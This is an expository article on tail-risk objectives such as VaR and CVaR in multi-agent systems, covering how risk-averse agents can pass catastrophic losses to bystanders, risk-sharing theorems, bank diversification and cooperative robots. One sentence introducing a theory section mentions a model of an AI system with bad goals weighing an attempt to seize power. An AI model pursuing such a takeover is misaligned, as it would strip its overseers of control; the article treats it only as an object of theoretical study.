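# Individual and joint tail-risk objectives: when risk-averse agents pass catastrophe on to others

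## What a tail-risk objective measures, and whose losses it counts

Tail risk is the risk of the rare, worst outcomes in a distribution. A flood insurer can have thirty good years and go bankrupt in the thirty-first, so its average year is a poor guide to how much capital it needs. Designers of automated agents face the same problem, and one common solution is to give the agent a tail-risk objective. The agent then chooses actions that keep its worst results tolerable, even if that lowers its average result.

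A tail-risk objective combines a statistic, which turns many possible losses into one number, with a choice of whose losses to include. That choice matters as much as the statistic, because an agent can often lower its own worst losses by moving them to someone else. An agent that is cautious only for itself may therefore endanger its neighbours, and may do the opposite of what an agent that is cautious for the whole group would do in the same situation.

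### Returns, losses and the tail

Much of the technical work on this subject comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to learn good policies (rules for choosing actions) for several agents at once (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The agents' joint action changes their shared environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

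An episode is a complete run from a starting state to an end state, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. A loss is a negative return with the sign reversed, so a return of −100 is a loss of 100. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, but nothing below depends on discounting.

The same policy can end well in one episode and badly in the next, so the loss L is a random variable. A risk-neutral agent considers only the mean, E[L], so it treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad, since both have a mean of 10. Anyone who thinks the gamble is worse needs another statistic. Two are widely used, and both depend on a tail level β, the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail.

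Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that L exceeds with probability no more than β:

VaR_β(L) = min { z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − β }

If the VaR at 10% is 50, losses exceed 50 at most one time in ten, but the VaR is the same whether those losses are slightly above 50 or overwhelming. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) regard this as a very serious shortcoming in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

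Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction β of outcomes. To compute it by hand, sort the outcomes from worst to best and collect them until their probabilities add up to β, counting only as much of the last one as the total requires. Then take the average. Rockafellar and Uryasev also give a formula that suits optimisation better:

CVaR_β(L) = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / β }

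At β = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean loss. As β shrinks toward 0, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, which *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) treats as the literal transcription of "average loss in the worst 100α% cases". Acerbi and Tasche state the tail fraction (their α is β here), while Rockafellar and Uryasev state the confidence level 1 − β, so a 5% CVaR in one paper is a 95% CVaR in another.

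The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR at the 99% confidence level with expected shortfall at 97.5% in banks' internal models of market risk (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Risk concentration and the mean-expected shortfall criterion*).

### Three objectives

An agent A and a co-player B act in the same game. The game also affects a bystander C, who has no move in it. The three parties' losses are L_A, L_B and L_C.

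**An own-tail objective** penalises the worst outcomes of the agent's own return. With CVaR as the statistic, A minimises CVaR_β(L_A). *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which every player has such an objective, possibly with different tail levels. A player's objective does not include others' losses, so other players affect it only through actions that change the player's own losses.

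This kind of caution can change the equilibria even among the players themselves. Wang and colleagues give a two-player example in which part of each player's cost comes from an uncertain interaction with the other. When both players minimise expected cost, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. When both instead minimise the average of their worst half of outcomes, the high values of that interaction weigh more, and the game has infinitely many equilibria. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same basic structure, in which each player applies its own risk measure to its own payoff, but covers a broader class of risk measures.

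**A joint-tail objective** penalises the worst outcomes of a quantity that combines the results of everyone in a named group. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation function. The simplest is the sum, which gives CVaR_β(L_A + L_B + L_C); other rules lead to different choices. A team with one common reward has a joint-tail objective when its designer applies CVaR to the team's return. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) does this for a group of drones that collect data from sensors. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) scores two-player games by the CVaR of each player's own utility in one setting, and by the CVaR of the two players' average utility in another.

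Adding up everyone's separate CVaRs can give a different result from taking the CVaR of their summed loss. Suppose B loses 60 with probability 6%, C loses 90 with probability 6%, and the two accidents never happen together. At the 10% level, B's CVaR is 36 and C's is 54, a total of 90. The CVaR of their summed loss is only 78, because the worst tenth of outcomes includes all of C's accidents but only two thirds of B's. The CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs, and the two are equal when the bad outcomes fall in the same event. This limit does not hold for VaR, which at the 10% level is zero for B and zero for C but 60 for their summed loss. An objective that covers a whole network therefore need not be a joint-tail objective in the sense used here. In *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026), for instance, agents cooperate to minimise the average of their local CVaRs.

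**A third-party-tail objective** penalises the worst outcomes for people other than the agent. A can minimise CVaR_β(L_B + L_C) directly, or keep it below a limit while pursuing something else. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar objective, adding the expected future return of others to an agent's reward. "Caring coefficients" set the weights on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's, so the agent can be anything from selfish to selfless. One variant replaces the average over possible futures for others with the worst future that has a nonzero probability. Another penalises making others worse off than they started but gives no credit for making them better off.

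The worst-case variant is almost a third-party-tail objective, but each "future" in it is a value function, which is already an expected return. If C faces a small chance of disaster within one future, the expectation averages that disaster with C's more likely outcomes before the agent looks for the worst case.

The question of whose losses count arises as a practical problem in research on automated driving. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) starts from the point that a collision is a different risk for each road user, because it can harm the people in one vehicle much more than those in the other. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) records two numbers for each encounter, the risk to the automated vehicle and the risk it imposes on the other party. Each number is the probability of a collision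 times the estimated harm, and the score for a planned route is the highest value along it. This score is the expected harm at the worst moment, not a CVaR. Designers have to decide whose losses count whichever statistic they use.

### Shield or abate

An example with one decision is enough to show how the three objectives differ. A hazard occurs with probability 10%, and A has three options.

- **Do nothing.** If the hazard strikes, A loses 100.
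- **Shield.** A pays 12 in every case. If the hazard strikes, the shield diverts it: A loses nothing more, but B loses 60 and C loses 90.
- **Abate.** A pays 12 in every case. If the hazard strikes, A loses a further 20 and nobody else loses anything.

| | Do nothing | Shield | Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss without the hazard (90%) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A's loss with the hazard (10%) | 100 | 12 | 32 |
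| B's and C's losses with the hazard | 0 and 0 | 60 and 90 | 0 and 0 |
| A's expected loss | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Expected loss of all three | 10 | 27 | 14 |
| A's CVaR, worst 10% | 100 | 12 | 32 |
| Joint CVaR of summed losses, worst 10% | 100 | 162 | 32 |
| CVaR of B and C together, worst 10% | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| A's VaR at 10% | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A risk-neutral, selfish A does nothing, because that option has the lowest expected loss, at 10. B and C are then completely safe, even though A did not consider them.

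If A instead minimises its own CVaR and everything else stays the same, it shields. Its expected loss rises by 2, but its worst-case loss falls from 100 to 12. The three parties' combined expected loss rises from 10 to 27, and their joint CVaR rises from 100 to 162. A was already selfish and had the same options before. Only its attitude to risk has changed, so in this example risk aversion itself creates the harm.

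A's act is an example of externalisation, which means lowering one's own risk, or raising one's own gain, by an act that raises the risk of others who receive no compensation. Compensation matters because if A had to repay B and C in full, shielding would cost A 162 whenever the hazard struck, and an own-tail agent would abate.

A joint-tail agent abates without any such rule, since 32 is the lowest figure in its row. Abating raises the average loss across the three parties from 10 to 14, so a risk-neutral agent that cared equally about all three would do nothing. Abatement therefore requires some aversion to tail risk as well as a wide enough view of whose losses count. The own-tail agent also prefers abating to doing nothing (32 against 100), so its caution would harm no one if the shield were unavailable.

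The third-party-tail objective rules out the shield but does not distinguish between doing nothing and abating. B and C lose nothing in either case, so both options score zero, although A's own worst case is three times as bad if it does nothing. A designer has to add a second criterion to choose between them. With the CVaR of B and C limited to zero, A does nothing if it minimises its expected loss and abates if it minimises its own CVaR.

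The joint objective also has a weakness, because someone has to choose whose losses it counts, and the group can pass losses on to anyone left out, just as a selfish agent can to its neighbours. Suppose abatement is impossible and the group consists only of A and B. Their joint CVaR is 100 if they do nothing and 72 if they shield, so they shield, and C loses 90 when the hazard comes. If the group also includes C, the joint CVaR is 100 for doing nothing and 162 for shielding, so the group does nothing.

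These results hold for a wide range of tail levels, not only 10%. For any β of 10% or more, A's CVaR is 10/β if it does nothing, 12 if it shields and 12 + 2/β if it abates. An own-tail agent therefore shields at every tail level below five sixths, which includes any level ordinarily called a tail. A joint-tail agent abates at every level below two thirds.

### The hazard that VaR leaves out

In the last row of the table, VaR at 10% is zero for doing nothing because the probability of losing more than 0 is exactly 10%, and the definition allows a probability of up to 10% beyond the threshold. It would still be 0 if A's loss from the hazard were a million. An agent that minimised its own VaR would do nothing and leave itself exposed to the full loss.

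The result is worse for B and C. Their combined loss under the shield is 150 with probability 10%, but its VaR at 10% is also zero, so a limit on third-party losses written in terms of VaR would allow the shield.

VaR is unstable in this example because the hazard's probability, 10%, is exactly at the threshold. Raising it to 11% moves A's VaR for doing nothing from 0 to 100. Acerbi and Tasche distinguish a lower and an upper quantile, and using the upper one gives a VaR of 100 even at 10%. The ambiguity also appears in the minimisation formula for CVaR, where the expression inside the braces equals 100 at every z from 0 to 100 if A does nothing. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the two ends of such an interval are the lower and upper VaR, so VaR could be either 0 or 100, while CVaR is 100 regardless.

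The same edge breaks a popular shortcut for CVaR, which many papers describe as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. For A doing nothing, VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the shortcut gives the plain average, 10. It gives 12 for shielding and 14 for abating. These are A's expected losses, so an agent that used the shortcut would act as if it were risk-neutral. Counting only losses strictly above VaR gives the right answer for doing nothing and for abating, but no answer for shielding, where no loss is above 12. Wang and colleagues write CVaR in both forms, which is fine in their setting because they assume a continuous distribution of costs. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that models built from a finite list of scenarios always have jumps of this sort, and designers often work from such a list.

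Self-driving cars are a less artificial example. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks the same set of vehicle trajectories by expected value, worst case, VaR and CVaR. With VaR at any confidence level up to 0.999 and a tolerance of zero, the best trajectory carries a small risk of collision. At the 0.999 level, this rule amounts to accepting a collision probability of up to one in a thousand, however bad the collision would be. Stricter choices of measure and tolerance change the ranking, and the paper concludes that no trajectory is best under every combination of measure and tolerance.

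CVaR fixes this fault in the statistic, but it doesn't change whose losses the agent counts. In the shield example, A correctly measures its own tail with CVaR, and B and C are worse off as a result. The example is also convenient, because the probabilities are known, the shield costs exactly as much as abatement, and it turns a loss of 100 into losses of 150. It doesn't show when agents that minimise their own tail losses behave like A, when the same caution protects the people around them, or what designers should measure instead when an agent's own tail is the wrong thing to measure.

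## Theory: how minimising one's own worst losses can move them to others

In the shield example, A moved its loss onto B and C in one deliberate step. Economists and financial mathematicians have described less obvious ways to reach the same result. Agents can trade risks among themselves until nobody's risk measure captures the worst outcomes, or they can all take the same sensible precaution and then fail together. An agent with little to lose can also ignore most of a very large loss, because somebody else will bear it.

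The models behind these claims are small. A model with two banks can prove that a certain kind of caution leads to a certain harm and identify the assumption the harm depends on, but it cannot establish how often the harm occurs, because the modeller chooses the probabilities and preferences. The conditions under which each mechanism stops operating are therefore more useful outside the model than the size of any effect.

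### Diversion, and how much of the loss comes back

A bore none of the 150 in damage that its shield diverted. Suppose instead that A bears a share r of it, because a court makes A pay part of the damage or because A owns part of B's business, and B and C bear the rest. When the hazard strikes, the shield now costs A 12 + 150r, while abatement still costs 32. Shielding is then cheaper for A only if r is below about 13%.

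The change at that point is abrupt. When r is 13%, A shields, which saves it half a unit and imposes a loss of 130.5 on B and C. A abates if r is 14%, and B and C then lose nothing.

The tail level β has no effect on this threshold. For any β of 10% or more, A's CVaR is 12 + 15r/β under the shield and 12 + 2/β under abatement, so A chooses the shield whenever 15r is less than 2. A risk-neutral agent that had to pick one of the two would use the same test. Risk aversion leads A to buy protection, and the returning share determines whether it buys the shield, which hurts others.

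More generally, suppose the shield costs c and diverts a loss D, and the best harmless option leaves A with a loss of m when the hazard strikes. At the 10% level, A shields while r is below (m − c)/D. If abatement is impossible, m is 100, the loss from doing nothing, and A shields until r reaches 59%. The threshold falls as the diverted loss grows. With abatement available, if the shield diverted 1,500 instead of 150, a returning share of 1.4% would deter A, provided A could pay it.

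Liability also restrains an own-tail agent only to the extent that the agent's bad outcomes coincide with everyone else's, because the returning loss has to fall among the agent's own worst outcomes. Suppose A faces an unrelated 10% chance of losing 500 in an accident that never happens at the same time as the hazard. A's worst tenth of outcomes are then all accidents. Its CVaR is 512 whether it shields or abates, whatever r is, so even an order to compensate B and C in full gives A no reason to prefer abatement. A's best option is now to do nothing, which gives a CVaR of 500.

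The share of a diverted loss that returns to the agent that diverted it tends to shrink as the number of parties grows. Suppose eight agents face the hazard in the same 10% of cases, and every diverted loss is spread equally over all eight. An agent that shields gets back an eighth of what it diverts, or 12.5%, which is just under the threshold. Each agent then loses 1.25 less by shielding than by abating, whatever the other seven do. If all eight shield, each loses 162 when the hazard strikes, compared with 32 if all had abated and 100 if all had done nothing. With seven agents, the returning share is 14.3%, which is above the threshold, so they abate.

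*Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2006) models the limiting case, a market with so many investors that none has a noticeable effect on the whole. A crash in this model reduces every investor to bare survival, including those who helped cause it. But no single portfolio changes the probability of a crash, so each investor ignores that probability when choosing a portfolio. Daníelsson and Zigrand add that an investor large enough to affect the probability, and aware of it, would still take too much risk, because most of the benefit of holding spare cash goes to others.

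### Trading the tail away

Agents can also move losses by agreement. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs with probability 15%. An agent that holds it alone has a VaR of 100 at the 10% level. If two agents instead agree to toss a coin when the loss occurs, and the loser pays all of it, each loses 100 with probability 7.5%. This is below 10%, so each has a VaR of zero.

The loss is as large and as likely as before, and CVaR still includes it. With the coin toss, each agent's CVaR at 10% is 75, for a total of 150. The total would have been 100 if one agent had kept the whole loss or if each had agreed to pay half. Two agents will therefore toss the coin if they minimise VaR, but not if they minimise CVaR at the same level.

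The coin toss is a case of a general theorem. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, restate it from earlier work by Embrechts and co-authors. If n agents use VaR at levels β₁ to βₙ and can divide a total loss X in any way they like, the lowest total they can reach is

VaR at level (β₁ + … + βₙ) of X.

Two agents at 10% can therefore act as if they had one allowance of 20%, and so ignore a loss with a probability of 15%. The theorem needs a source of randomness fine enough to divide any event, and in practice a coin or a random number generator is enough. To reach the minimum, the agents share the loss evenly up to a threshold. One of them, depending on the event, takes all of the excess, whose size does not enter the calculation.

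If the levels add up to 100% or more, the total has no lower limit. For example, ten agents at the 10% level who start with no risk could draw lots and have the loser pay M to each of the other nine. Each agent loses 9M with probability 10%, which its VaR does not count, and gains M the rest of the time. Every agent's VaR falls to −M even though each now faces a large loss that did not exist before, and the agents can make M as large as they like.

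Liu and colleagues give the example of a financial institution that divides its losses among subsidiaries, each of which must hold capital equal to its own VaR. VaR is still common for credit and operational risk. They prove that requiring each subsidiary to use the highest VaR across a set of plausible probability models changes only the threshold beyond which the severity of a loss stops counting. The institution can still split the loss to lower its total capital requirement, by as much as half for some common loss distributions.

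*Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (Lauzier, Lin and Wang, 2023) shows how far three or more such agents can split a loss. In an example modelled on one in the paper, three agents that use VaR at 10% share a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A single agent holding the whole loss would have a VaR of 90. Instead, the first agent pays the whole loss if it is above 90, the second if it is between 80 and 90, and the third if it is below 80. Their VaRs are 0, 0 and 70, so the first agent has a VaR of 0 even though it bears the worst tenth of all outcomes.

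This division is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division improves one agent's figure without worsening another's. The paper proves that some division of this kind, in which at most one agent at a time bears more than its minimum loss, is Pareto optimal whenever the total loss has a lower bound and the agents' levels add up to less than 100%. If the total loss varies continuously, a division in which all shares rise together is never Pareto optimal. The paper also notes that these agents are not risk-averse in the standard economic sense, which requires an agent to dislike any increase in the spread of its outcomes that leaves the mean unchanged. The problem in the coin toss therefore comes from the statistic the agents minimise, and their concern for themselves is not enough to cause it.

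Truly risk-averse agents gain nothing from splitting a loss in this way. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "scapegoat allocation" for a division in which one agent bears the whole loss in any given event and the others bear nothing. Risk-seeking agents tend toward such divisions. A standard theorem shows that any division of a loss can be replaced by one in which all the shares rise and fall together and each agent's risk has the same mean and no more spread. Strictly risk-averse agents will therefore accept only divisions of that kind. Agents that minimise CVaR are risk-averse, though not strictly, and this is enough to prevent any gain from the coin toss. The CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs, so agents with the same tail level cannot bring the total of their CVaRs below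 the CVaR of the whole loss.

Agents with different tail levels still have a reason to trade. Suppose P minimises CVaR over its worst 5% of outcomes and Q over its worst 20%, and P faces a 4% chance of losing 100. This risk gives P a CVaR of 80, but would give Q a CVaR of only 20. If P pays Q 50 to take it, P's CVaR falls from 80 to 50 and Q's falls from 0 to −30. Both are better off by their own measures, and the risk has moved to the agent that gives less weight to extreme losses.

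*Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Ghossoub, Zhu and Chong, 2024) proves a result of this type for a broad class of risk measures that inflate or deflate the probabilities of bad outcomes. It considers only divisions in which no agent's share falls as the total loss rises, so that no agent gains by misreporting its loss. Each additional unit of loss then goes to the agent that gives the least weight to the chance of the total reaching that level. In one common family of these measures, the agent most averse to tail events covers the total loss up to a threshold that losses exceed about 37% of the time. The agent least averse to tail events covers everything above the threshold, and everyone else bears only fixed payments.

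The same paper applies the theory to monthly flood losses in California, New York and Texas from 1978 to January 2024. Losses averaged about $33 million a month in Texas, $11 million in New York and $1.6 million in California. The paper assumes preferences that make Texas the most risk-averse of the three, and the optimal arrangement leaves California and New York with all of the variability. Texas pays for this through its contribution to the pool. Different assumed preferences would have allocated the risk differently, so the result is little guide to what these states would agree to.

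A trade like this becomes externalisation only when someone outside the agreement has to pay. Q took the risk knowingly, at a price it preferred to having no deal, and insurance routinely moves risk to those who mind it least. The subsidiaries in Liu and colleagues' example may likewise all consent to the division of their parent's losses. But if each holds no capital because its VaR is zero, its creditors are exposed to a loss that nobody paid them to bear. Q's low figure could also reflect either a real tolerance for risk or an expectation that it will be bankrupt before it has to pay the full loss.

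### Precautions that make failures coincide

Agents can endanger others without passing any loss on to them. The best-known example is diversification, in which a bank spreads its money over several assets so that no single bad investment can ruin it. If other banks invest in the same assets, their portfolios become similar, and a shock that bankrupts one bank also bankrupts the others.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) analyse this tension in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In the simplest version, two banks each divide their money between two assets. Losses on the assets are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than under a bell curve, and a bank fails if its total loss is too large. Each bank minimises its own probability of failure by holding equal amounts of both assets, but the probability that both banks fail is lowest when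 each puts all its money in a different asset.

Society's preference between these arrangements depends on how much worse two failures are than one. Beale and co-authors set the cost of k simultaneous failures at k^s. With s = 1, two failures cost exactly twice as much as one. With s = 2 they cost four times as much, and with s = 3 eight times. If the banks fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail together with probability p₁₂, the expected cost is

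p₁ + p₂ + (2^s − 2) p₁₂.

At s = 1, the last term is zero and the expected cost is the sum of the two banks' failure probabilities. Each bank already minimises its own failure probability, so there is no conflict. At any higher s, joint failures carry an extra cost that neither bank takes into account.

A version with round numbers shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose each asset independently loses 80 with probability 8% and 200 with probability 2%, and otherwise loses nothing. A bank fails if it loses more than 60. A specialised bank fails whenever its asset loses money. A diversified bank survives if only one asset loses 80, since its share of that loss is 40, but it fails if either asset loses 200 or both lose 80. Both diversified banks hold the same portfolio, so they always fail together.

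| | Each bank specialises | Both banks diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's probability of failure | 10% | 4.6% |
| Probability that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |
| Each bank's CVaR, worst 10% | 104 | 68 |
| Joint CVaR of summed losses, worst 10% | 136 | 136 |
| Expected cost, s = 1 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Expected cost, s = 2 | 0.22 | 0.184 |
| Expected cost, s = 3 | 0.26 | 0.368 |

Diversifying cuts each bank's failure probability by more than half and also lowers its CVaR, so a bank with either objective will do it. However, the probability that both banks fail more than quadruples. With these numbers, diversification is still better for society unless two failures are more than five times as costly as one (an s of about 2.3).

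The fourth row of the table shows a weakness in the simplest joint-tail objective. The two banks together own all of both assets in either arrangement, so their summed loss and its CVaR are the same. A planner minimising that CVaR would therefore have no preference between the arrangements. To distinguish the arrangements, the planner needs an aggregation function that gives extra weight to failures that happen together, as k^s and some systemic risk measures do.

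The conflict also depends on how extreme the losses are. If the loss were 80 instead of 200, a diversified bank would fail only when both assets had losses, which happens 1% of the time. Double failures would be no more common than under specialisation, and diversification would be better for everyone. More capital weakens the conflict too. If each bank could absorb a loss of up to 100, specialisation would be preferable only when s exceeded about 3.6.

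A greater variety of assets can remove most of the problem. With four assets of the same kind, each bank could diversify over its own pair. Each would still fail with probability 4.6%, but both would fail together only 0.2% of the time. Beale and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators reward banks for diversifying differently from one another, which might also reduce the need for additional capital. In their models, the system-wide exposure to risk and diversity of banks' holdings largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. The models do not determine the value of s, and measuring how similar real banks have become requires data.

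The exponent s stands for the economic disruption that follows several failures at once. In *Inefficient Diversification*, Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2012) focus instead on the harm to the banks' depositors. In the simple version of their model, a customer has money in two banks and gets back c from a bank that survives and a smaller amount from one that defaults. A bank earns a fixed profit if its investments return more than a set threshold, and nothing if they return less. Although the bank's owners are risk-neutral, this threshold leads it to choose the portfolio that is least likely to default.

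A risk-neutral customer wants the same thing as the banks, because her expected payment depends only on how often each bank fails. If she is risk-averse, losing money in both banks at once hurts her more than twice as much as losing it in one, so she also cares whether the failures coincide. With the probabilities in the table, she would prefer specialised banks if a double failure were more than five times as bad for her as a single one. The threshold is five, as before, because the number of times worse a double failure is for her takes the place of 2^s.

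Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi list three conditions the conflict requires besides a risk-averse customer. Default has to be costly enough to break the smooth link between a bank's returns and what it pays out. The banks have to choose their investments from the same pool of assets. The customer has to be unable to specify a bank's investments in a contract, since otherwise she could forbid the portfolios she dislikes. In this model, the banks do not harm each other. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi also review models in which banks that fail together have to sell assets at the same time, which pushes down the price for all of them and makes the conflict worse.

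Regulators often limit how much risk each institution may take. Daníelsson and Zigrand show, in a model of a market crash, that such limits can also concentrate risk. The investors differ in how risk-averse they are, but each has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with utility 1 − exp(−αw) over wealth w, so an investor's caution does not change as it grows richer. Some investors, such as banks, face a VaR limit, while others, such as hedge funds, do not. After everyone has invested, firms may suddenly ask shareholders for cash in proportion to their holdings. If too many shareholders have borrowed heavily and cannot pay, production collapses.

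Without a limit, each investor's holding of the risky asset is proportional to 1/α. Suppose four investors hold eight units between them, and two are bold (α = 1) and two are cautious (α = 3). The bold investors hold three units each and the cautious ones hold one each. A regulator now limits one bold investor to two units. Somebody has to hold the unit it gives up, so the price falls until the other three want it. The unregulated bold investor's holding rises from 3 units to 3.6, and each cautious investor's rises from 1 to 1.2. The limit has made one investor safer, but most of the risk it shed has moved to the unregulated bold investor.

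Daníelsson and Zigrand prove that tightening the limit makes a crash less likely in the model, assuming all investors start with the same assets. Because the price has fallen, the unregulated investors pay less for each unit and keep more of their wealth in cash, even though they hold more risk. Transferring risk to the least cautious party is therefore not always harmful, since the outcome also depends on whether that party can meet its obligations when the bad event comes.

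In the model, the limit also makes prices more volatile. It makes unrelated assets move together, because an investor that reaches its limit after a shock to one asset has to cut its holdings of the others as well. If every investor is subject to a limit, the market may fail altogether. For example, four investors limited to 1.5 units each can hold only six of the eight units, so the other two have no buyer at any price. Daníelsson and Zigrand also cite an earlier model by Basak and Shapiro (2001), in which investors with a VaR limit may take more risk in the worst states than investors without one.

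### Losses beyond the agent's own ruin

An agent cannot lose more than it has, so its own losses stop at bankruptcy, while the damage to others can keep growing. In Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's model, for example, a bank that defaults earns zero however large its shortfall. Suppose an agent worth 50 has to choose between a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world 10,000 and a 2% chance of losing its own 50 without harming anyone else. In the accident, the agent would lose only its 50. Its CVaR over the worst 2% of outcomes is therefore 25 for the accident and 50 for the harmless risk, so it chooses the accident. The joint CVaRs are 5,000 and 50. Even if a court set the returning share at 100%, the choice would not change, because the agent has no more money to pay. If it had more than 100 at stake, whether in wealth or in a bond that it forfeits after an accident, it would prefer the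 harmless risk. That threshold is only 1% of the damage because the harmless option risks a loss of only 50. If avoiding the accident meant a 2% chance of losing 1,000 instead, the agent would need more than 2,000 at stake to prefer the harmless risk.

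## Theory: when aversion to one's own losses protects others

In the shield example, the act that hurt B and C was also A's safest option, so A harmed them by being cautious. Other harmful acts are gambles for the agent that commits them. An agent that fears its own losses may avoid those acts even if it cares about nobody else.

Theorists have worked out two such cases in detail. In one, agents share a goal but cannot fully rely on each other, and each agent's fear of being let down makes it do more of the work. In the other, an AI system with bad goals could try to seize power, but it might fail and lose a modest income.

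### Preparing for a worse partner

Strategic risk aversion is aversion to uncertainty about what other players will do. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of this aversion in games where all players receive the same reward R and player i's utility is R − c_i, where c_i is the cost of its own effort.

A strategically risk-averse player judges each strategy as if an adversary could change its partners' behaviour. The adversary tries to make the player worse off, but it pays a price for departing from what the partners really do. The player maximises

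min over p of { E_p[R − c_i] + KL(p, x) / τ },

where x is the partners' actual strategy and p is the adversary's replacement. KL divergence measures how far p departs from x. It is zero if the two are the same, grows as p favours actions that are rare under x, and is infinite if p includes an action that x never uses. The number τ is the player's degree of risk aversion. When τ is close to zero, changes are so expensive that the adversary makes none, and the player is risk-neutral. When τ is very large, changes are almost free, and the player prepares for the worst partner it could have.

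For example, suppose a partner does its part 90% of the time, and the player gets 10 when it does and nothing otherwise. With τ = 0.1, the player acts as if the chance of failure were about 23% instead of 10%. With τ = 0.5, it acts as if the chance were about 94%. The distortion also grows with the stakes. With only 1 to gain, the player would act as if the chance of failure were about 11% at τ = 0.1.

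This objective is mathematically the same as the CARA utility of Daníelsson and Zigrand's investors, with risk aversion of strength τ, but it applies only to uncertainty about partners. The players also choose somewhat randomly, to a degree set by a second parameter, ε. An equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium that accounts for both the risk aversion and the randomness.

### Two robots and one load

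Qu and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing an object toward a target. Suppose the target requires a total force of 100. The shared reward is −½(total force − 100)², and each robot's private cost is half the square of its own force.

A risk-neutral robot closes half of the gap it expects its partner to leave. Each robot therefore pushes with an average force of 33.3, and together they reach two thirds of the target. They would be better off if both pushed harder, but neither counts the benefit to the other.

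Risk aversion makes up for part of this. In general, each robot's average force for a target a is a/(3 − τε/2). (The paper's main text gives a/(3 − τε), but the game in its appendix leads to the formula used here.)

| τε | Average force of each robot | Partner's force each robot prepares for | Total force | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −2,222 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 80 | −2,000 |
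| Approaching 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | −2,500 |

The combined utilities leave out a constant that depends only on ε. At τε = 1, each robot pushes with 40 but prepares for a partner that pushes with only 20. That partner would leave a gap of 80, and the robot covers half of it, as it ordinarily would if given such a pessimistic forecast. As τε approaches 2, each robot prepares for a partner that contributes nothing on average. When τε is 2 or more, the adversary can make the expected loss infinite, and the equilibrium no longer exists.

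Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result (Theorem 4.1) for games in which the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of the players' total action and private costs are quadratic. In these games, the expected shared reward rises strictly with risk aversion wherever the equilibrium exists. They call this a "free-lunch" theorem because making a single agent more robust usually lowers its performance.

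However, the theorem is about the shared reward before subtracting the cost of effort. In the robot example, combined utility is highest at τε = 1. When τε is above about 1.7, both robots are worse off than if they were risk-neutral, although the object ends up closer to the target.

The theorem also holds if only one player becomes more risk-averse, but the gain is then uneven. Suppose ε = 1 and one robot has τ = 1 while the other stays risk-neutral. The cautious robot pushes with 50 and its partner cuts back from 33.3 to 25, so the total is 75. The partner's utility improves from −1,111 to −625, while the cautious robot's falls from −1,111 to −1,562. The cautious robot protects its partner at its own expense, which is the reverse of what A did with the shield.

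### Free-riding

A player free-rides when it leaves most of the effort to its partner and still collects the shared reward. Qu and colleagues measure free-riding as the difference δ between the two players' expected costs. Their Theorem 4.5 covers two-player games with a finite number of actions, a symmetric shared reward and the same cost function for both players. If

τ > C/δ²,

then no equilibrium has free-riding greater than δ. The constant C depends on the rewards, the costs and ε.

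Intuitively, a free-rider depends on its partner's effort, so the adversary can hurt it most by making the partner stop working. A free-rider that fears this has to do some of the work itself. The proof uses the related fact that, as τ grows, each player cares less about what its partner really does and more about the worst the partner could do. In a symmetric game the worst case is the same for both players, so their strategies converge.

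In a simple example from the paper, a job is worth 1 to each of two players, either can do it alone, and each player who does it loses 0.4. At ε = 0.2 without risk aversion, the game has one symmetric equilibrium and two unequal ones, in which one player works about 88% of the time and the other free-rides, working about 20% of the time. The unequal equilibria disappear once τ exceeds about 0.8. The theorem's bound is loose here, because it guarantees that free-riding will fall below this level only when τ is above about 33.

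The unequal arrangement is unfair, but it isn't inefficient. The trouble comes when players trained in different pairs meet.

| Pair | Chance that nobody does the job | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and free-rider | 9% | 1.38 |
| Two workers | 1% | 1.27 |
| Two free-riders | 65% | 0.55 |
| Two risk-averse players (τ = 10) | 4% | 1.28 |

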